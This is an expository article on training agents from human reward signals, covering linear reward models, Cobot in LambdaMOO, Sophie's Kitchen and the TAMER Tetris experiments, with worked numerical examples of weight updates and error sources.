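# Learning from Human Reward Signals, and What Linear Reward Models Can Represent

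## Human reward and linear reward models: the basic ideas

Learning from human reward is a method of training a computer program in which a person watches the program act and signals approval or disapproval, and the program changes its behaviour to get more approval. In a typical session, the person might watch the program play Tetris. She presses one key for "good" when a piece lands neatly in a gap and another for "bad" when it leaves a hole, but most of the time she presses nothing. After a few minutes the program should play better, even though it is never given the game's score.

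The method is closely related to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns from numerical rewards how to act. In reinforcement learning, a programmer normally writes the rule that assigns rewards, often based on a game's score. Researchers call this environmental reward. Human reward is the number, usually positive or negative, that a person gives in real time to judge what the agent has just done. The literature has several names for it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses "reinforcement", the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) uses "evaluative feedback", and *The Defense Talk* (Knox, 2012), which presented Knox's dissertation, uses "human-generated reward".

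### The learning problem

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. In Tetris, it consists of the board and the falling piece. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as placing the piece in a particular position. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and learning to act means finding a good policy.

Reinforcement learning usually puts these parts together in a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

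G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.5, a reward of 8 that arrives third adds 2 to the return. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next reward, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

A programmer who specifies an MDP, including its reward function, also determines which policies are best. Knox and Stone wanted the trainer to have full control over what the agent learned, so they removed the reward function and called what remained an "MDP\R", a notation they took from Abbeel and Ng. The agent receives a sequence of states and can act in each. Occasionally it also receives a positive or negative number from a person, which correlates with that person's opinion of its recent actions. The person understands some measure of performance that the agent never sees, and the agent must learn the policy that does best on that measure. Knox and Stone called this the shaping problem, after the animal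 trainer's practice of rewarding successive approximations to the desired behaviour. Their test tasks had scores, but the experimenters used them only to evaluate the agents.

Human reward carries little information. A press of the "bad" key doesn't indicate what the agent should have done instead. The signal also arrives late because people need time to react, and on a fast task the agent may have acted several times by then. Silence is ambiguous because the trainer may be content or may have looked away. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that a move that earned praise early on earns nothing later.

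### What each kind of teaching asks of a person

Because of those drawbacks, a person might instead show the agent what to do. In learning from demonstration, the person performs the task, by remote control or with her own body, and the agent records which action she took in which state. Each record is more informative than a key press because it contains the right action. But the person has to be able to do the task, and some tasks are too hard for almost everyone. Knox and Stone give the examples of piloting a helicopter and controlling a robot with more moving parts than a simple interface can handle. An agent that learns by imitation also tends to end up no better than the person it imitated. Judging a task is often easier than doing it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a trainer who gives evaluative feedback need not be an expert at the task, as long as she can judge the agent's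 behaviour accurately.

A person giving advice states a rule of the form "in this kind of situation, do that", which can cover many states at once. In 2009, most systems that took advice required the trainer to write the rule in a scripting or programming language, which excluded most people. That problem was specific to its time, but Knox and Stone also raised a more lasting one. A trainer may see that the agent did badly without being able to work out why, in which case she has no advice to give but can still press a key to give feedback.

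A fourth kind of teaching uses comparisons, in which the person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. This suits tasks in which a single action is hard to judge but the outcome of a second or two of motion is much easier, such as moving a simulated body quite unlike a human one. It can also save human effort. Zhang and colleagues report that in the system Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, people needed to give feedback on as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions. However, the method needs more computation. In *Deep TAMER*, a 2017 study of real-time human reward with deep neural networks, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues put the requirement at around 10 million simulated steps during the interaction with the person, while their own agent needed a few thousand steps and no simulator running in the background. They were promoting a rival method, but the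 difference in scale is clear. Comparisons later became a standard signal for training the reward models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Linear reward models

An agent can use human reward directly, as if it were a game score, or it can first learn to predict it. Knox and Stone chose prediction, assuming that the trainer has a function H(s,a) in her head that assigns a number to action a in state s, and that her key presses are samples of it. The agent learns an estimate of this function, Ĥ, called a reward model, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

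They expected this to work because a trainer can anticipate the consequences of a move. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a game may be due to any of hundreds of earlier actions. An attentive person can look ahead, decide that a move will cause trouble later, and press "bad" within seconds. If she does so, her signal already accounts for the move's long-term effects, and the agent can be myopic without harm. Learning H then becomes a supervised learning problem, which means fitting a function to examples of inputs and correct outputs. Whether real trainers judge this way is an empirical question, and later researchers disputed that they do.

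The simplest reward model in common use is linear. The designer first chooses features, numbers that a program computes from the state and the action. In Tetris these might be the holes that a placement creates and the lines it clears. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

Ĥ(s,a) = w · f(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + w₂f₂(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a)

Here f is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and d is the length of each list. Suppose the weight on new holes is −2 and the weight on cleared lines is 3. A placement that clears one line and creates one hole scores 3 − 2 = 1, and a placement that does neither scores 0, so the agent prefers the first. The designer supplies the features, and the agent learns only the weights.

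A linear reward model is linear in its weights, so doubling all of them doubles the prediction. The features can be any function of the raw observation, including a nonlinear one.

Take a toy car that a trainer wants in the middle of its lane. Let x be the position to which a steering action brings the car, with −1 at the left edge, 0 in the middle and 1 at the right edge. The trainer gives +1 for the middle and −1 for either edge. A model with only a constant feature and x itself can draw nothing but straight lines, and the straight line that comes closest to these three points is flat. It predicts −1/3 everywhere, so the agent has no reason to steer at all. Now add x² as a third feature. The weights 1, 0 and −2 give

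Ĥ = 1 − 2x²

which matches the trainer at all three positions. The model is still linear, since it is still a weighted sum. Products of features do for interactions what squares do for curves. When an agent balances a pole, for instance, a fast swing is bad if the pole is falling and good if it is coming back upright, and a linear model can express that once it has a feature that multiplies angle by speed.

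The number of these features grows quickly, however. With two raw numbers, each raised to the power 0, 1 or 2 and then multiplied together, there are 9 possible features. With ten raw numbers there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and each one needs a weight.

To find the weights, the agent can use gradient descent, which makes a small correction after each signal. Suppose the trainer gives h for an action with features f. The model's squared error on that signal is (h − w · f)². Moving the weights a little in the direction that reduces this error fastest gives the update

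w ← w + α(h − w · f)f

in which α, the step size, is a small positive number and the constant factor of 2 from the derivative has gone into it. The term in brackets is the trainer's number minus the model's prediction. If the prediction was too high, weights on positive features go down, and a feature whose value was zero keeps its weight. In the lane example, start with all weights at zero and let the trainer press "bad" at the right edge, where the features (1, x, x²) are all 1. With α = 0.1 each weight drops to −0.1. The prediction for that position moves from 0 to −0.3, and the error shrinks from 1 to 0.7.

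Knox and Stone used this rule in their experiments and also divided delayed signals among recent actions. Their framework did not require a linear model. It required a learning algorithm that could update after each signal, follow a trainer whose standards shift, and generalise to new states. They said that training a multi-layer neural network by backpropagation would also qualify.

They also pointed out that Ĥ need not equal H. The agent only compares actions within a state, so it behaves correctly whenever Ĥ ranks those actions in the same order as H. Suppose the car can only reach the middle, a point halfway to the right edge, and the right edge, and the trainer's rewards there are 1, 0.5 and −1. The best-fitting straight line predicts about 1.17, 0.17 and −0.83. All three predictions are wrong, but they rank the positions correctly, so a model too simple to match a trainer's rewards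 can still be good enough to act on.

### Three ways a reward model can fail

When an agent with a linear reward model plays badly, it is tempting to blame the linearity. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, offer a more careful way to divide the blame. They compare a trained model with the best possible predictor and split the excess error into a sum:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

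Because the sum uses the best possible predictor as its baseline, it leaves out inconsistency in the trainer's feedback. If a trainer praises a move once and scolds the identical move another time, no model can predict both responses.

Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best weights, because the model cannot represent the target. The lane model without x² has this error, and a million more key presses at the same three positions would leave its best line just as flat. Removing the error requires a different family of functions, which may mean using a neural network or may only mean adding a feature.

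Estimation error comes from having a limited sample. Suppose the lane model has its x² feature, but the car only ever visits the middle and the right edge. Gradient descent from zero, run for long enough with a suitable step size, settles on the weights 1, −1 and −1. These reproduce the trainer's signals exactly at both positions. At the left edge they predict +1, the same as for the middle, although the trainer would have given −1. The model could represent the right weights, but the data were not enough to determine them. This is generalisation error, and richer models are more prone to it. For a model with d weights and n examples, Bottou and Bousquet give a basic bound on estimation error proportional to √(d/n), so a hundredfold increase in weights raises the bound tenfold for the same number of examples. The bound assumes independent examples, but in a live training session the agent's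 own behaviour affects which states come up, so the bound is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best weights for the data at hand. In the lane example, each "bad" press at the right edge multiplies the remaining error there by 1 − 3α. With a step size of 0.001, about 74 per cent of the error remains after a hundred presses. With a step size of 1, each press multiplies the error by −2, so the predictions overshoot by more each time. Bottou and Bousquet observe that optimisation error hardly matters when examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, since the computer can keep working on the same examples until it reaches the best fit. A human trainer provides few examples, but an agent that learns only once from each signal leaves the spare computing time unused. Knox and Stone accepted that with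 small steps their model might never reach the trainer's true function, and relied on the ranking being correct.

The agent plays badly in all three cases, but a researcher who has kept the trainer's signals can often tell the failures apart. For a linear model under squared error, the researcher can compute the best weights directly. If those weights predict much better than the ones the agent learned live, the training procedure was at fault. If the best weights fit the recorded signals but predict new ones poorly, the model is failing to generalise. The fault lies in what the model can represent only if the error persists however much varied data the model receives, and even then the limit comes from the weighted sum together with the features someone chose to put into it.

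Warnell and colleagues did not separate these cases. When a linear model of human reward failed on raw images from the Atari game Bowling and their deep network succeeded, they wrote that the linear model probably failed because it is "insufficient for the pixel-based state input". A model can be insufficient in any of the three ways. Their system also differed from the linear one in its loss function and in how often it learned from each signal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. Judging the claim that linear reward models fail on images requires knowing which failure occurred and with which features.

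## Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen: human reward used directly, without a reward model

Before Knox and Stone, researchers who trained agents with human reward mostly fed it directly into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Two well-documented examples are Cobot, a program that chatted in an online community, and Sophie, a simulated robot that learned to bake a cake. Work on both also produced early measurements of how people give reward.

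The idea has a forerunner in animal training. A dog trainer can pair the sound of a small clicker with a reward until the click works as a reward on its own. Kaplan and colleagues applied this "clicker training" to a robotic dog, and Blumberg and colleagues to a simulated one that learned sequences of actions and associated them with verbal cues. Knox and Stone define clicker training in the strict sense as allowing only positive signals. In *TAMER*, which introduced their method of modelling a trainer's reward, Knox and Stone (2008) objected that neither group had evaluated its dog with an explicit performance measure. Without one, it is hard to say how well the dogs learned, or whether the method would work on more complex tasks.

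### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between the rooms of a mansion, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort", which the others in the room see as actions. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. At first it only responded to them, by chatting and answering questions about who interacted with whom. In May 2000, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*, its developers added a reinforcement learner so that it could speak unprompted. They expected that hand-written rules about when a remark was welcome would be inaccurate and soon out of date, so they let the users teach it.

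Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. Three of them were to stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had never seen interact. Four started a conversation about sports or politics, either by proposing the topic or by quoting a sentence from that section of the *Boston Globe*. The other two started a "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a phrase, such as one about being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot took its phrase from something a user had recently said.

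Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time to send Cobot a positive or negative number. Verbs such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, but for less. Cobot credited any feedback that arrived before its next action to its most recent action, and its learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. Cobot's actions were minutes apart, so a user's slow reaction did little harm. A more likely error was that a user rewarded one of Cobot's ordinary replies, which the learning algorithm did not control, and the credit went to an unrelated action.

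Cobot kept a separate value function and policy for each user. The features described the user's situation: how active the user was, how much others addressed the user, how many of the user's favourite companions were present, which kinds of verbs had been used recently, how busy the room was, which room Cobot was in, and whether there had been recent roll calls. Another feature was always 1 when the user was present. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) explain that a table of values would not work because several features were real numbers, which made the number of possible states infinite. They instead used a linear function with nine weights for each feature, one per action. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was high, and a negative weight made it less likely. When several users were in the room, Cobot chose from a mixture of their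 policies.

Cobot learned a separate policy for each user partly because data was scarce. It received fewer than 700 rewards and punishments a month, and a single policy for everyone would have needed extra features to record which of roughly 250 people were present. Isbell and colleagues also wanted to stop a few enthusiastic trainers from dominating Cobot's behaviour, and some users did turn out to be enthusiastic trainers.

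Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, from 254 users. Of these, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. For the great majority of users, the learned policy stayed close to choosing all nine actions equally often. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of feedback, and add that many users may not have had strong or consistent preferences. Neither cause has much to do with linearity, and a more flexible function would have had even more weights to set from the same small amount of feedback.

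The dedicated trainers got much clearer results. User M gave feedback on 594 actions and seemed to love roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for this user with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback on 69 actions, and Cobot learned to choose social commentary with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if every choice were equally likely. When either user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's preferences, and it became more uniform again when they left.

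Isbell and colleagues also checked whether any user's preferences depended on the situation. They treated the nine weights of each feature as a vector and measured its angle to the vector of the constant feature's nine weights. If the two vectors point the same way, the feature only strengthens a preference the user already has, while a wide angle means that it changes which actions the user prefers. For most users, no feature had a wide angle. But for User O, who seemed to dislike repeated roll calls, two of the roll-call features had angles of about 40 degrees. For User P, who had followed Cobot to its own room and trained it there in private, the angle for the current-room feature was 22 degrees. The evidence that these were real preferences is thin, since the researchers' only outside check was their own observation of the users, which they call anecdotal.

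So a linear function could represent some preferences that changed with the situation, but not all. Suppose a user enjoys roll calls among friends in a busy room and among strangers in a quiet one, but finds them irritating among strangers in a busy room and among friends in a quiet one. A weighted sum of busyness and friends present gives the two welcome cases the same total score as the two irritating ones, so no weights can score both welcome cases high and both irritating cases low. Cobot would also have needed the product of the two features, and more feedback to set its weights.

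Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which is a bad result by the usual standard of reinforcement learning. Isbell and colleagues argue that this standard doesn't suit human trainers. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that amused them at first could annoy them later. Satisfied users also stopped giving feedback. The records of Users M and S support the second explanation, since both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned what they liked. The total amount of feedback, including both praise and punishment, also fell, which would be odd if users were simply getting angrier. However, the records don't show whether users who stopped giving feedback were satisfied or tired of training, and the learner would receive no feedback in either case.

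### Sophie's Kitchen

Sophie's Kitchen was a video game that researchers at the MIT Media Lab built to study how people teach. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) describe a kitchen with a shelf, a table, an oven, flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The agent, Sophie, could turn left or right, pick things up, put them down, and use one object on another. To bake a cake, it had to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, pour the batter into the tray, and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, brought an environmental reward of −1 and restarted the task. The task had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

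Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each action a in each state s. This number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts well. After every step from s to a new state s′, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Sophie used a step size α of 0.3 and a discount factor γ of 0.75, and its reward r was the sum of the human and the environmental reward. Suppose every entry is zero, Sophie tips the flour into the bowl, and the trainer sends +1. The entry for that action rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie picks up the flour and reaches the state where it can do this again, the entry for picking it up rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the trainer sends nothing. Over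 many attempts, praise for a late step also raises the entries for the steps that led to it.

Eighteen people trained Sophie by dragging the mouse up or down to send rewards between −1 and +1. They could first click on an object to mark the reward as being about that object. The algorithm ignored these marks, which were there only to show what the trainers meant. Participants earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. All but one taught Sophie the task, although a software error interrupted four sessions, and some analyses cover only 13 people.

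The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many trainers tried to use them to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had just used. Thomaz and colleagues also looked for praise that only guidance could explain, namely praise for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Nothing had yet been achieved with the object, so the trainer must have wanted Sophie to pick it up. Fifteen of the eighteen trainers gave such praise at least once. Q-learning cannot use such praise as guidance. If Sophie had just turned to face the shelf, the praise was credited to turning, and picking up the bowl gained no direct credit.

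Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, modified the agent so that it could take guidance as well as reward. A second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. This supports their view that an agent should suit the way people want to teach. The result doesn't show how much harm the misread praise had done, because guidance also gives the agent information that the rewards didn't contain.

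The trainers also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8 per cent on average. Most people already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the bias did not arise simply because Sophie earned more praise as it improved, as Thomaz and colleagues had first suspected. They suggested instead that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that people stopped punishing it because punishment had no visible effect. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's later experiments, reports some support for the first explanation, since praise and punishment evened out once trainers had a separate way to encourage the robot itself. In another experiment, Sophie responded to punishment by undoing its last action, and it learned faster. The bias matters when designing the learner because later experiments showed that mostly positive reward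 can mislead an agent that adds up rewards far into the future.

Sophie's trainers averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Cobot's history had led Thomaz and colleagues to expect a decline. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. They also noticed that messages about objects had no special effect, and many stopped sending them. The differences in setting are enough to explain the contrast with Cobot, since Sophie's trainers had a definite goal, a short session and a payment that depended on the result. The MIT Media Lab concluded in its project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, that an agent should let the trainer see what it intends to do, for instance by looking at the object it will use next.

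### Unseen states and absent trainers

Sophie's table had a separate entry for every action in every state. If the trainer praised Sophie for adding flour while the spoon lay on the shelf, the entry for adding flour while the spoon lay on the kitchen table did not change. Sophie had to learn each case separately, even though the spoon's location made no difference. This is practical in a small kitchen, but in Tetris an agent rarely sees the same board twice, so its table would have no information about nearly every position.

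This failure occurs because each reward directly changes only one entry in the table, and nothing carries over to similar states. The table can hold any value for any entry, so it has no approximation error on the states it distinguishes. It is also a linear function, with one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Cobot's function was linear too, but its features were shared between states, so what it learned from a user on one busy evening applied on the next. Cobot therefore already generalised through function approximation, although Knox and Stone (2008) presented this as something that set their system apart from earlier work on human reward. The distinction does hold for Sophie.

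Their other criticism is that neither Cobot nor Sophie learned to predict the trainer's reward. An entry in Sophie's table combined the trainer's judgement of an action with environmental reward and the reward the agent expected later, so nobody could tell from it what the trainer thought of that action. Sophie could still act when the trainer was gone, as the final test required, because the table remained. But an agent that keeps learning without the trainer can lose what it was taught, because standard Q-learning treats a step without reward as a reward of zero. For example, if praise alone has raised the entry for a task-ending action to 1, each repetition after the trainer leaves multiplies the entry by 0.7, and after five repetitions it is down to 0.17. Sophie chose at random among actions whose values were within a set margin of the best, so once the entry fell to within that margin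 of the alternatives, Sophie would no longer reliably choose the praised action.

The designer can prevent this by switching learning off when the trainer leaves, but then the agent stops improving. An agent with a reward model can instead keep learning from its prediction of the reward the trainer would have given. The prediction is also useful while the trainer is present, because trainers may give less feedback once the agent does what they want, as Cobot's most dedicated users did.

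## TAMER in Tetris: the first linear model of a trainer's reward

Knox and Stone called their framework for modelling the trainer TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The first version, which they tested on Tetris in 2008, used a linear reward model.

### The algorithm

The Tetris board was 10 cells wide and 20 high, and it has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states. The agent did not steer each piece left and right as a human player does. A subroutine listed the final positions that the falling piece could reach, and the agent chose one of them. For each piece it went through the following steps:

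1. The agent computes the features of the current board.
2. For every possible placement, it works out the board that would result, removes any full rows, and computes the same features again. It looks no further ahead, because the game draws the next piece at random.
3. It subtracts the current board's features from those of each resulting board. Knox and Stone called the results "delta-features", and the model receives no other description of the action.
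4. It multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the products to get a predicted human reward.
5. It makes the placement with the highest prediction, and picks at random if several are tied.
6. While the next piece falls, the trainer may judge the placement just made. If she does, the agent corrects its weights.

With Δf for the list of changes, the prediction is w · Δf and the correction is the gradient rule for linear models:

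w ← w + α(h − w · Δf)Δf

The agent has already chosen its next placement when the signal h arrives, so it can repeat a mistake once before the correction takes effect. The step size α is the only number the designer sets by hand.

The features came from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who had also used them in a linear function. They were:

- the heights of the ten columns
- the height of the tallest column
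- the nine absolute differences in height between neighbouring columns
- the number of holes, meaning empty cells with at least one block above them in the same column

Knox and Stone put the total at 22, but this list has only 21. The missing feature may be the constant 1 that designers often include in a linear model. If so, it had no effect, because a constant is the same for every board and its delta-feature is always zero. No feature counts cleared lines, but they still affect the model's inputs by lowering the columns.

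A version with two features, the number of holes and the greatest height, shows how the agent learns. Both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1. The agent makes a placement that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one row, so the change is (2, 1). The model predicts 0, the trainer presses "bad", and the error is −1. The new weights are

(0, 0) + 0.1 × (−1) × (2, 1) = (−0.2, −0.1)

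Holes get twice the penalty that the height of the tallest column gets because they changed by twice as much. Suppose the next piece has two possible placements. One adds a row to the tallest column and creates no hole, so its change is (0, 1) and its predicted reward is −0.1. The other covers an empty cell without raising the tallest column, so its change is (1, 0) and its predicted reward is −0.2. The agent picks the first, although the trainer has never judged either kind of placement.

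For a given set of weights, the agent would pick the same placement if it skipped the subtraction in step 3 and scored the resulting boards directly. All the candidates start from the same board, so the subtraction changes every prediction by the same amount.

It does affect learning, however. Suppose the board already has ten holes and the trainer praises a placement that adds none. If the model scored whole boards, the praise would raise the weight on holes, and the agent would start to favour them. TAMER leaves that weight unchanged because the number of holes did not change. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) reported in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that the agent learned nothing appreciable when they modelled reward as a function of the state alone. Their explanation was that the trainer would then have to rank a huge number of states correctly, whereas with a model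 that also takes the action into account, she only has to make the best action in each state rank highest.

### Silence, changing standards and greedy choice

If the trainer presses nothing, the agent skips the correction. Silence is ambiguous, and counting it as a reward of zero would make the agent forget its training, as Sophie could once its trainer had left. In the two-feature example, suppose the agent counts silence after the (0, 1) placement as a zero. The prediction was −0.1, so the error is 0.1 and the weight on height moves from −0.1 to −0.09. Each further silent placement like this would shrink the weight by another tenth. Most trainers in the Tetris experiment had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth of ten games, so their agents would have spent the second half of the session forgetting.

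Knox and Stone also wanted recent signals to count for more than old ones, since they expected trainers to raise their standards. Knox and colleagues gave the example of teaching a dog to touch a coloured circle on a wall. The owner first praises the dog for walking up to the wall, then only for touching it, and then only for touching it higher up. A learner that weighted all the signals equally would still be influenced by the owner's earlier, lower standards.

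A constant step size alone makes old signals fade. In the example, the first press moved the prediction for the change (2, 1) from 0 to −0.5, halfway to the trainer's −1. Another press on the same kind of placement would move the prediction halfway to the new signal and halve the influence of the first. In practice the fading was slower. In *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) advised a step size of 0.01 or less, which they used in their own agents. At 0.01, each new press on that placement would reduce the influence of earlier ones by 5 per cent.

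The evidence that trainers raise their standards was weak. Knox and colleagues pointed to the decline in Cobot's feedback, but users may have given less feedback because they were satisfied. *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), describes an indirectly relevant experiment. The researchers told 27 people that they were teaching a Tetris agent and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording of one. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. If people adjust their standards for the sake of a pupil, it made little difference here. Both groups could still have become stricter as the play improved.

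The agent acts greedily, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Most reinforcement learners also try other actions now and then, because otherwise they might settle on a mediocre action and never discover a better one. Knox and Stone found that TAMER agents could usually do without this exploration. If the agent keeps choosing a poor action, the trainer keeps punishing it until that action's predicted reward drops below another's, and the agent then tries the other action. The method fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

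In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues compared greedy agents with two groups of agents programmed to sometimes choose placements they ranked lower. One group did this more often when the trainer's feedback dropped off, on the theory that misbehaviour would get the trainer's attention. Each agent in the other group followed the feedback record of another agent's trainer, so its misbehaviour didn't depend on its own trainer's feedback. After training, the researchers switched learning off and had all the agents play greedily. The agents that had been greedy throughout cleared significantly more lines than either of the other groups.

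Apart from these choices, a TAMER agent is close to an ordinary reinforcement learner such as Sarsa, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action from the agent's own experience. To convert a linear Sarsa agent into a TAMER agent, Knox and Stone advised replacing the game's reward with the trainer's signal, setting the discount factor to 0, choosing actions greedily, skipping the update when the signal is zero, and turning off the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier actions. This advice is for tasks with at least a second between actions; faster tasks need a way to divide a delayed signal among several actions. Later experiments examined the discount factor of 0, which makes the agent myopic.

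### Nine trainers and ten games

Nine people trained agents in the 2008 experiment. Five were well versed in artificial intelligence and four had no background in computer science. The trainers knew nothing about the features or the learning method. They pressed "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval, and could press a key several times to strengthen the signal. The instructions suggested punishing anything related to a pattern they disliked and heavily rewarding a move they had been waiting for. Whoever trained the best player could choose between Russian vodka and a dinner. A run lasted ten games, or about a quarter of an hour. Each person practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone report the results from the third.

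The agents started out placing pieces at random, and by the third game they cleared an average of 65.9 lines. A line has ten cells and a piece has four, so a game of that length uses roughly 165 pieces. The trainers had therefore seen only a few hundred placements. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
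|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

No other method in the table played well after three games. The genetic algorithm did not change its initial policy until game 500, and policy iteration and the cross-entropy method did not change theirs until game 100. This supports the claim that human reward can let an agent learn in far fewer games. Learning from fewer trials would matter for a robot that wears out or a car that can crash. It matters less for Tetris, since a computer can play thousands of games without anyone watching.

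Some of the comparisons are less one-sided than they look in the table. Ramon and Driessens, who built the relational learner, also tried a version that cleared about 42 lines by its third game. They rejected it because it lost its skill by the fifth game and never recovered. Policy iteration is listed with a zero for game 3, but Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that it began with hand-coded weights that already cleared about 30 lines per game.

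The TAMER average is uncertain because it comes from nine agents playing a game with a lot of luck. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which alone added 90 lines to the group's average and raised it well above the supposed peak at game 3. Most of the agents had stopped learning by then, so Knox and Stone attributed the jump to chance.

They also claimed that TAMER was the only method that modelled a function and clearly did not unlearn in Tetris. Their evidence came from one of the researchers, who trained an agent for longer. Most of the nine trainers stopped once the agent played satisfactorily, so their results can't show what further feedback would have done.

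### Why the agents stopped improving

65.9 lines is a low score for a linear function of these features. Szita and Lőrincz used the cross-entropy method to find weights for a linear combination of the same features, and their best player cleared almost 350,000 lines per game. The method draws many sets of weights at random, plays games with each, keeps the sets that clear the most lines, and draws new ones close to them. Since subtracting the current board's features doesn't change the agent's choice, a TAMER agent with their best player's weights would make the same placements. The model could therefore represent excellent play, but training with human reward had not led the agents to such weights.

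Knox and Stone suggested two possible causes, based on what they called an informal analysis. One was the constant step size, which keeps the weights from settling because the latest few signals always move them away from the values that best fit all the signals. If a trainer presses the wrong key or judges two similar placements differently, the weights shift in response. A smaller step reduces these shifts, but a few hundred small corrections may not move the weights far enough from zero.

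The other methods' results partly support this explanation. Knox and Stone's own Sarsa agent, which also corrected its weights a little at a time, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Policy iteration used the same features in a linear function but fitted the weights to data from several games at once, and it reached thousands of lines. But it also had a better starting point and played far more games than the TAMER agents. Both methods predicted long-term reward from the game, which may be harder or easier to fit than a person's opinion.

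The second suggested cause was that the linear function was strong enough to express a good policy but too weak to model human reward. At first this seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's point that the model only has to rank actions as the trainer does. In 2009 they wrote this condition, for any two actions a₁ and a₂ in a state s, as

Ĥ(s,a₁) > Ĥ(s,a₂) ⟺ H(s,a₁) > H(s,a₂)

where H is the trainer's reward function and Ĥ is the agent's model of it. In practice the agent needs even less than this, since only the top-ranked action affects its behaviour, and Knox and colleagues observed that trainers are usually satisfied with any of several good policies. So if some set of weights ranks the placements well, it is not obvious why the model should also have to match the trainer's numbers.

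It matters because TAMER fits its weights to minimize the squared error in predicting the trainer's numbers, not to give the best ranking. If the model can match the numbers exactly, those weights also give the right ranking, but otherwise they may give a worse ranking than other weights would.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has a single feature, the change in the height of the tallest column, and the trainer judges placements on two boards. On the first, the piece must add either two rows or three. She gives +3 for two rows, because it was the best move in a difficult position, and −1 for three. On the second board, the piece can add no rows or one, and she gives +1 for none and −1 for one. On both boards she prefers the lower stack, so any negative weight ranks the placements correctly. But the weight with the smallest squared error over all four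 judgements is

w = (3×2 − 1×3 + 1×0 − 1×1) / (2² + 3² + 0² + 1²) = 2/14 = 1/7

This weight is positive, so the agent prefers the taller stack on both boards. Repeating the same four judgements a thousand times would give the same answer, and a smaller step size would bring the agent closer to it. The trainer praised a placement for being better than the alternatives, but the model's inputs don't include the alternatives, so fitting it credits her praise to the two extra rows.

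Adding a constant input of 1 would fix this example. The best fit would then be 0.8 minus 0.2 times the change in height, which ranks both pairs correctly. A constant feature of the board would not help TAMER in this way, because the subtraction removes it. The real agents had many more features, which may have let them distinguish such placements. Whether their trainers gave rewards in this pattern is unknown, because Knox and Stone tested neither of the causes they suggested.

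The results on misbehaving agents fit the second cause too. Knox and colleagues described their linear model as "not highly expressive" and thought that fitting it more closely to bad placements had probably made it less accurate on good ones. Given enough data, a model that could match the trainer everywhere would not have this trade-off. They also considered simpler explanations, such as the misbehaviour frustrating the trainers and making their feedback worse.

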